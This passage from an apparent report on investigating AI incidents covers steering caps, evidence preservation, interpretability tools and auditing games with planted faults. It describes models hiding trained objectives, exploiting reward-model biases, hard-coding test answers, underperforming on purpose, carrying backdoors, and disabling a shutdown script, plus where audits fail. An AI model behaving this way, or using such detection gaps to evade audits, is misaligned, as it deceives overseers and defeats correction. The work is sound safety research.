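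This is a good result for such a small intervention, but it would not be enough to contain a serious failure. Without a cap, between 65% and 89% of these attacks worked, depending on the model, so at least a quarter of the attacks would still work with one. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor by comparing scores on these same tests, so the result would probably be somewhat worse on new ones.

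The replayed conversations are closer to an incident. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen encouraged the belief and called the user a pioneer. When the researchers replayed the same messages with the cap on, Qwen was more cautious and did not reinforce the delusion. In another conversation, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, it recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. The user messages were fixed in advance, so the replays could not capture how real users would have reacted to the different replies.

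These conversations resemble some of the harm from the GPT-4o update, but this cap might not have contained it. The Assistant Axis holds a model to its default character. In April 2025 the default character was itself the problem, so a floor calibrated on the updated model might have kept it flattering users. OpenAI would have needed a direction for flattery itself, or a floor taken from the previous version.

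Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models that reason before answering, and they describe use in a real product as an open problem. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports one difficulty, which is that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages. An operator who calibrates a cap on English conversations may therefore leave some users unprotected and disrupt normal replies to others.

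### What steering costs

Experiments with plain steering have found more damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests seven behaviours in four models, pushing each behaviour up and down, for a total of 56 cases. Each test looked for the most effective amount of steering that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within a fixed limit. With a limit of 1%, no amount of steering was acceptable in 32 of the 56 cases. This was true of only one case at 3% and none at 5%. The test was deliberately strict, since it used the worst of the three benchmarks and a cautious estimate of each loss, so some of the 32 failures may reflect uncertainty in the measurements. Still, an operator who can't accept a loss of more than 1% would often be unable to use plain steering.

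Benchmarks also miss changes in how a model answers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on between a third and a half of the others tested. The typical effect was modest, about 0.2 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Nearly two thirds of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse. An operator in a hurry could therefore learn a lot by first checking whether the steered model's answers have become longer or shorter.

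A direction in a model's activations that detects a failure well may be useless for stopping it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that someone has trained a model to show when it meets a secret trigger. They steered 16 models along a direction from a probe that other researchers had designed to catch backdoored models, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user facing a real backdoor would not know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. However accurate the probe was, the operator has to test the intervention itself on the actual failure and read the replies.

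### Steering in a public service

The closest public example of steering in a commercial service was meant to restrict use rather than respond to a failure. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added a safeguard that made the model less helpful to people developing frontier language models. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted, listed steering vectors as one possible method, along with changing the prompt and lightly retraining the model. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic and would not tell users when it did. Anthropic gave no measurements of how well steering worked.

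AI researchers objected strongly, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go openly to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had chosen hidden safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release them quickly (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Visible ones take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden version plausibly conflicted with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, under which the model should be open about any way it is not helping fully.

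Hidden steering would also be a poor practical choice in an incident, because the operator would lose one of its main ways of learning that the containment measure was causing harm. Users can complain about a mistaken refusal, but they may never notice that an answer is subtly worse.

### Reporting before the cause is known

Some developers will have to report a serious incident while they are still containing it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Many model failures will not be serious enough to require a report, and the flattering update probably would not have required one.

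A developer can usually say within 72 hours what happened, who may be affected and what it has switched off, but it often can't give a reliable cause. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Three days later, it blamed a combination of changes, only one of which involved that feedback. AISI published its account a week after the alert and still could not say when the agents had understood that their actions were real. Microsoft advises responders to separate what they know from what they suspect, which would also suit a report to a regulator.

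The full explanation can take much longer. Anthropic disclosed the first three of its hacking-test incidents on 30 July 2026 and published the results of its detailed analysis 41 days later, on 9 September.

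## Finding the cause

Containing a failure can destroy the evidence of its cause. For instance, an operator who rolls a model back may overwrite the faulty version. Investigators therefore start by deciding what to keep.

### Preserving the evidence

Ideally, the operator would have every activation the model computed during the failure, but storing them all takes too much space. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, computes 8,192 numbers per layer for each token and has 80 layers. At 2 bytes per number, that makes

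8,192 × 80 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 megabytes per token. The text of the token takes up about 4 bytes. A service with 10 million sessions a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would produce about 13 petabytes of activations daily.

The operator can recompute nearly all of a model's activations later from the exact weights, text and settings. An investigator feeds the recorded tokens back through the model. The model doesn't have to choose any tokens, so the randomness of the original run doesn't matter. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, as much as the activations for 107,000 tokens, but the operator has to save them only once per version. The text has to contain everything the model received or wrote, including the system prompt, the tool results and any reasoning hidden from the user.

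Recomputed activations can differ slightly from the originals because chips and software round numbers differently. This usually makes little difference, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an exception when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number and included a scoring rule in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, but this result depended on small details of rounding, and they apparently could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service. An operator should therefore also record the hardware, the software version and the sampling settings (the rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities).

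If the developer deletes the model version that failed, investigators can still read the transcript and search the training data, but they can't question the model, resample the failure or recompute an activation. They could run a later version on the same transcript, but its behaviour would be evidence about the later version. A business that rents a model can't save the weights itself, so it has to ask the provider to keep them. Good records also make outside review possible. For example, Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of its hacking-test incidents.

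### The serving system

Investigators should check the software that serves a model before they look for a fault in the model itself. This software routes each request to a server, runs the model's calculations and picks the output tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in this software that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic the wrong way, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.
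- On 25 August, a faulty configuration began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- In late August, new code for picking tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and Anthropic removed it in the belief that it had fixed the underlying problem.

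Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. It identified the root causes on 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

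The second fault looked similar to the one in the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which answered English prompts in Russian because of faulty training data. Comparing platforms is one way to tell such cases apart. The Thai and Chinese characters appeared on Anthropic's own service but not when customers used the same models through Amazon or Google, so the weights could not be the whole explanation. Investigators can also run the recorded reply through a correctly working copy of the model and recompute the probability of each token. If a token gets almost no probability, something outside the weights probably caused it. Recomputed activations alone would be misleading in such a case, because they would look normal.

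Anthropic fixed the routing and reversed the other two changes. It could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

### The instructions

The next possible cause to check is the text that the operator adds to the model's prompt. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. They included "You tell it like it is" and a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic,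 extremist content*. xAI removed the code and published the new system prompt.

xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This goes too far. Plenty of people could read an instruction to be blunt without praising Hitler, and a different model might have managed it too. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably contributed. Czopek also pointed to another change. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had told Grok in its public instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

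Resampling can distinguish between these explanations. An investigator would run the same posts through Grok with both sets of instructions, with each alone and with neither, then repeat the runs on another model. If only the outdated lines produce the antisemitic replies, and they do so in both models, the instructions are the main cause. If they do so only in Grok, the lines are a trigger rather than the root cause, and removing them stops this failure but leaves a model that may respond just as badly to another careless instruction.

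### Questioning and rerunning the model

If the failure persists on healthy servers and no instruction explains it, the cause probably lies in what the model learned. Investigators can start with the chain of thought, comparing each action with the reasoning immediately before it to find where the model settled on its course of action and what evidence it disregarded. This works to the extent that the model can identify its reasons for acting and writes them down. Anthropic initially took Claude Mythos 5's statements about a simulation largely at face value, but later withdrew that interpretation.

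Reviewing long transcripts requires automation, and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify passages of reasoning. It trusted comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is slightly too strict will be too strict in both conditions.

Investigators can also ask the model follow-up questions. They can sample many answers at many points in the transcript to see how the answers change during the run. The method assumes that the model will answer honestly and that the question doesn't supply the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that even an honest answer can mislead, because the question may prompt the model to connect clues that it hadn't connected while acting.

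Resampling doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the procedure:

1. Sample 30 replies to each prompt.
2. Have a second model look for unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an investigating agent propose possible causes and run 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
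4. Have a separate judge check whether the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, an open-weight Gemma model made a coding mistake, and the proposed cause was a function's misleading parameter names. Anyone can test this explanation by renaming the parameters and checking whether the model still makes the mistake.

Thirty replies before an edit and thirty after are enough to detect a large effect. If the behaviour falls from 18 replies in 30 to 3 in 30, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. A drop from 18 to 15 could easily be due to chance, and detecting a drop of that size 80% of the time would require nearly 400 replies before the edit and as many after.

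The main assumption is that the edit changes only the thing under study, but a rewritten tool result may also look less natural, and the model may react to that. Rerunning an agent for several steps requires another model to simulate the tool results. If investigators restart the run late in the transcript, the model may continue a course of action just because that course is already under way. Starting earlier reduces this problem but leaves more of the run to simulate. A successful experiment identifies the part of the input that mattered, but it doesn't explain why training left the model sensitive to it.

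### Tracing the behaviour to training

To find that out, investigators can work out what sort of example could have taught the behaviour, search the training data for it by keyword or by meaning, and read the matches. A search like this confirmed the cause of the Russian replies. It only works if the developer kept the data and the harmful examples are recognisable. If a tendency arises from many individually harmless examples, the search may find nothing. A match only suggests a cause until somebody trains a model without those examples and the behaviour disappears. That test is expensive for a large model.

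If a failure appeared after an update, investigators can narrow the search for its cause by comparing the model versions from before and after the update. They run both versions on the same texts and subtract the old version's activations from the new version's. For example, if the difference points along a direction that represents flattery, the update has shifted the model's activations toward flattery, and investigators can see this before anyone reads the model's replies. The comparison requires an old version without the fault, and it is easiest to interpret when the update changed little else.

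*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared activations in this way. The agent inferred the subject of the extra training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. That training was narrow, though, and an update like the one to GPT-4o combines many changes.

### Reading the model's activations

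An investigator with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can run the transcript through the model, list the most active features at the tokens around the failure, and work out what each one represents by reading other texts that activate it strongly. An unexpected feature suggests a hypothesis, which the investigator can test by steering or by editing the prompt. This depends on the SAE having a feature for the relevant concept, which it may lack if the concept was rare or absent in its training texts. In that case, the investigator will see only related features.

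A natural language autoencoder doesn't limit the investigator to a fixed list of features. Of its two copies of the model, the verbaliser writes the descriptions and the reconstructor rebuilds activations from them. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Researchers run the original model on a text, take its activation h at one layer and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes several descriptions of it.
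3. The reconstructor receives each description, without h or the original text, and produces a rebuilt activation ĥ.
4. Each description gets the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², and reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that score well.
5. The reconstructor's weights also change slightly, to bring ĥ closer to h.

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8, 0). From the description "warm praise for the user's plan", the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.7, 0.1), and the reward is −0.02. From "a recipe for soup", it produces (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the reward is −1.04. The verbaliser will then write more descriptions like the first. (The researchers also modify the reward slightly in practice.)

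A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation, because it has never received one as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the guesses. This alone typically gave a reconstruction score of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training roughly doubled. When they skipped this preparation in early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

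An investigator who relies on an NLA assumes that if its text is good enough to reconstruct an activation, the text also describes that activation correctly. This assumption can be badly wrong. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA for a small model started from deliberately implausible guesses. It reconstructed activations almost as well as the other NLAs, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

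Training an NLA for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. So an investigator has to choose which tokens to describe, which usually requires some idea of where things went wrong.

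### Tests with a known answer

In a real incident, nobody can look up the correct explanation. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. This exercise is called an auditing game.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known audit exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the automated graders used in training. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and avoided recommending doctors. The auditors had to discover the objective behind these habits, which was to get high scores from the graders.

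Three of the four teams succeeded, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth, the only black-box team, could only query the model, and it failed. This is just one team, and it lacked both the weights and the training data, so it is hard to say how much the white-box tools contributed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes much of the success to the training data.

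Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so later tests use AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent with tools for conversation, data search and interpretability solved the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The data search and interpretability tools were both important. However, the SAE helped only if its training data had included the planted documents, which suggests it worked partly as another way of searching them.

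In the 2026 NLA benchmark, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the same kind of model and succeeded if it showed that the model's habits exploited known biases in reward models. Anthropic reports that when agents had no access to the training data, those with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Those without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

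This gain is the best evidence so far that reading activations can reveal a root cause that the other methods miss, but attempts still succeeded only 13% of the time. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time, though somebody would have to recognise the correct report. The researchers also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature in this model. NLAs from a later layer described individual habits but never the motive behind them. Investigators of a new failure wouldn't know which layer to choose.

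Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the planted documents, did well with search alone, and the NLA did not improve their results. Giving agents the later training data as well made them perform worse, because they assumed the fault came from that data and spent their time searching it.

AuditBench covers many more faults. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

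The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which was also black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confession.

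| Test | What the auditor had to do | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing game, 2025 | Find the motive | The only team failed | 3 of 3 teams succeeded, with training data |
| NLA benchmark, 2026 | Find the motive without training data | Under 3% (also with white-box tools other than NLAs) | 12% to 15% with an NLA |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Name the behaviour | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | Below 51.6% for every tool |
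| *Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026 | Predict which edits change the behaviour | Baseline: reading the transcript | No improvement |

The results come from different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. In AuditBench, the agent has to discover what is wrong with the model, and varied prompts are a good way to provoke odd behaviour. After an incident, investigators usually know what the model did and want to know why, a task closer to the auditing game.

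The agent was also responsible for some of the white-box tools' poor results in AuditBench. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected answers. The SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features. On models with a hidden hostility to AI regulation, the SAE raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, though two of the black-box tools reached 15.

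The result from Karvonen and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some copies could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). Copies with any of these tools did no better than copies with only the transcript. The tools' outputs usually included both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but both were generally visible in the transcript already. The outputs almost never identified the causal link between them.

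Most of these behaviours were simple, and the tools may do better on a model that is hiding something. But investigators who can still run the model can make an edit and measure its effect, so they don't need to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. That seems right, so an NLA is most useful for suggesting which experiment to run.

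Black-box methods can also miss problems. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Openly hostile models are easier to identify. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and accused neither of the two harmless models.

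In all these games, the designers also planted a single fault. Narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, so a fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be harder to trace. Such a fault may not have a single source, and a team that has searched for weeks without finding one can't easily tell whether it doesn't exist or they missed it.

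## Checking whether an interpretability finding is strong enough to act on

Investigators can find a cause that isn't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of the time. The analysis picked out spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers have a similar problem, because many of their methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

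### Chance hits

The salmon analysis tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. An investigator who searches a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the cause of a failure can easily make the same mistake. Suppose they screen 1,000 features for ones that are more active in the failed transcripts than in normal ones, using a test that wrongly passes 1% of irrelevant features. About 10 irrelevant features will pass. If two other features really are connected to the failure and both pass, only two of the 12 hits are real. At the same error rate, screening the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would produce about 300,000 false hits. A false hit may still have a striking label, such as "concealment", so finding one striking feature is weak evidence of the cause.

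The investigator could make the test stricter by dividing the 1% threshold by 1,000. This keeps the chance of even one false hit below 1%, but it may also reject the two real features. Retesting the 12 hits on new transcripts is often better, because on average only 0.1 of the 10 false ones would pass again. Retesting removes most hits that passed by chance, but it doesn't correct systematic errors. For example, if the failed transcripts are all longer than the normal ones, features that track length will pass both times.

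### Random networks and random directions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an experiment on BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance, even though the model was untrained. A random network still produces different activations for different words, so the probe itself could presumably learn which words go with good reviews.

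Suppose a probe for deception is right 85% of the time on a real model and 80% of the time on a copy with random weights. Most of its success comes from the wording of the transcripts, so it is poor evidence that the model represented its own behaviour as deceptive, though it may still be a good alarm. Investigators can run a similar check on a large model with less compute by randomising one block of layers or by shuffling the labels before they train the probe.

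For steering, the equivalent control is a random direction. Suppose steering along a suspected direction cuts failures from 18 in 30 runs to 5 in 30, and the investigator repeats the experiment with 20 random directions of the same length. If none of them reduces failures as much, the p-value is 1/21, just under 5%. Getting down to 1% takes 99 random directions. If the suspected direction was the best of 1,000 candidates, the fair comparison is with the best of 1,000 random ones. In *Ghost Hunt*, a control like this showed that a direction meant to detect backdoors was no better than chance at switching them off.

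### A second dataset

People usually label a neuron or feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. (A neuron is a single unit inside a model's layers, and its activation is one number.) Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this method can mislead. A neuron's top sentences seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme changed with the dataset. This is partly because any one dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The researchers recommended testing on several datasets.

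Transcripts from a single incident cover a narrow range of situations. If every failed run took place in a hacking exercise, a feature that seems to represent recklessness may just represent hacking. To tell which, the investigator needs hacking runs in which the model behaved well and runs on other subjects in which it behaved recklessly.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem in 2025 while training probes to recognise harmful requests. Their harmful and harmless examples came from different sources and had small formatting differences, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets. SAE features revealed the formatting differences, and the researchers cleaned up the data.

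### Changing the representation

A feature can pass all these checks and still have no effect on what the model does, so investigators change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers at Anthropic described a small, clear example in November 2025. Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly answered all 129 questions in a set, each with two possible answers. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the fall to one refusal feature, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Steering against that feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

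This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the wrong answers. An intervention can also produce a behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first tracks whether the user is grateful, but no later layer uses it. The second causes flattery, but is zero in all the texts under study. An investigator takes a run with a grateful user, (1, 0), and copies its component along the direction (0.6, 0.8) into a run with an ungrateful user, (0, 0). The result is

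0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)

The second number is no longer zero, so the model starts to flatter. In ordinary use the gratitude number has no effect on anything, even though this result makes it look as if the model flatters people because they are grateful.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition. They also argued that the illusions Makelov found in practice came from how that study trained and evaluated its interventions. The toy case shows that the error is possible, but not how common it is. The error matters most to someone who wants to explain a failure, because someone who only wants to stop it can check whether the intervention works.

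A failed intervention can also mislead, because networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. When a researcher removes one, another may take over. If removing either of two pathways alone changes nothing, the investigator should try removing both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this redundancy as a deeper problem than careless statistics, because several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. More data of the same kind can't show which is right, though a new kind of intervention might.

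### A second method

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons. A probe and an SAE applied to the same transcripts will both pick up any quirk in those transcripts. Editing the prompt and resampling doesn't involve activations, so it makes a better second method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies from Claude Opus 4.6 with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. For the Russian replies, the strongest confirmation came from the mismatched examples in the training data.

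### A simpler baseline

A finding may be correct but add nothing to what a simpler method would have found. Smith and colleagues checked whether this was true of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850, which came from different sources and included unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets.

The researchers had expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to do better on new prompts because it would be less able to learn irrelevant details. But a probe that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which suggests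 that the SAE was discarding information about harmful intent. These results, and similar ones from other groups, led the team to cut back its basic research on SAEs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached much the same conclusion. SAEs beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods were also about as good as SAEs at spotting poor data, a use that Smith and colleagues had counted as a success for SAEs. SAEs still look most useful for discovering things nobody has thought to label, as in the auditing games. Smith and colleagues were particularly hopeful about using them to debug mysterious failures, which is much of what an incident investigator does.

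A fair baseline depends on what the operator has available. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's own neurons to detect harmful text, without training or labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An operator in the first hours of an unfamiliar failure has few labels, so the fair comparison is with keyword search, and the neurons are worth trying. A week later, when more examples have been labelled, a trained classifier will probably be better.

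Investigators can sometimes explain a model's behavior by reading its chain of thought and changing its prompt, without examining its activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The model seemed to be protecting itself, but after reading its chain of thought, the researchers suspected that it was confused because it could not both finish its assigned task and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

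### Invented and borrowed descriptions

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need extra checks because their output reads like an explanation even when some of it is invented. The white jacket in the couplet about the rabbit was a harmless invention, but "The model suspects that this is a test" could also be invented, and could do much more damage if investigators believed it.

The verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, is also a capable language model that can draw its own conclusions. For example, NLAs can report a user's occupation when the conversation contains clues to it. The original model may have inferred the occupation, or the activation may contain only the clues, from which the verbaliser inferred it. This distinction could matter in an investigation into whether a model had inferred that a target was real or only had evidence of it in its context.

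An NLA's description may also just restate the transcript. To check, an investigator can give the transcript to a second model that has no access to the activations and ask what the model under investigation was probably thinking. Only information in the NLA's description that is missing from this guess counts as evidence from the activations. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, NLAs and similar tools added nothing that improved predictions.

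*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of recent research, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the verbaliser may hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. The second objection is right. The first is a little too strong, because researchers can edit a phrase in the description and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match, as they did when they changed the rabbit to a mouse. A phrase that passes this test is much better supported than an untested one.

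### Matching the evidence to the decision

Few findings will pass every check, and many decisions don't require one that does. The right standard depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would notice it.

| Decision | If the finding is wrong | Enough to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Investigators lose some time | One striking feature or NLA description |
| Block a session | A user loses some work | Error rates measured on recent traffic |
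| Retrain the model | The failure remains and other behaviour may change | A change to the representation or the prompt that changes the behaviour, beats random controls and works on other data |
| Tell the public why the model acted | People rely on a false account | All of the above, agreement from an unrelated method, and a list of the explanations still open |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its formal requirements, which seems right when a team is deciding whether to open an inquiry. A team that investigates all 12 hits in the earlier example wastes effort on the 10 false ones but finds both real ones.

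An operator can block a session without knowing why a probe flagged it. A probe that responds to the wording of a request can still flag the right sessions, but it may stop working when the traffic changes, so the operator has to keep measuring its errors. If the possible harm is severe, the operator can reasonably block on much weaker evidence.

Retraining needs causal evidence because it takes longer and can damage behaviour that was fine, but the developer can at least test whether the new model still fails in the same way. A public explanation can't be tested like this, so if Anthropic wrongly said that a model attacked a company because it believed the company was simulated, the mistake might go unnoticed. A developer can therefore usually be more definite about what a model did, and what would have stopped it, than about why it acted. Anthropic's investigators roughly followed this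 rule with Claude Mythos 5, treating their interpretability readings as less certain than the transcript.

Orgad and colleagues recommend that researchers start a project by identifying the problem they want to solve and who will act on the answer. In an incident, this also makes it harder for investigators to lower their standard of evidence once they find an attractive explanation.

### The dispute over aims

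The two largest company teams in the field have both moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team gave its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). It had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a better score made possible. It learned more from trying SAEs on practical tasks, where other methods often did better. It now starts with a task that has a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first. The team considers complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, though it doesn't rule it out, and thinks partial understanding has already proved useful.

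Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey writes that it now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He first cites growing demand for such research. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and incidents have created a need to trace the causes of misbehaviour and explain them clearly to the public. These reasons would hold even if the older research had been going well.

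Those who still want full understanding reasonably object to how this approach selects research. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability work has high overheads and has to compete with black-box methods that avoid them. Researchers then keep the methods that perform best, which may not be the ones that teach them most about the model. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research sometimes produces the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do.

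During an incident, an operator should use whatever works, so it is reasonable to require interpretability methods to beat simpler baselines. That requirement is harder to justify when planning research. Reading the chain of thought is a hard baseline to beat today, but it may become less useful as models write down less of their reasoning. If researchers had kept only the methods that beat it, they would then have few alternatives ready.

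### How legible are neurons?

The most optimistic case for full understanding is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026. In it, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers gave up on studying neurons too early. They had found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and attributed this to superposition, the packing of many concepts into fewer numbers. Cammarata now thinks that most of these mixtures are related concepts that grew out of one another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

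Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of these sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. If this is right, investigators could study a model directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for it. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job, and some samples were small.

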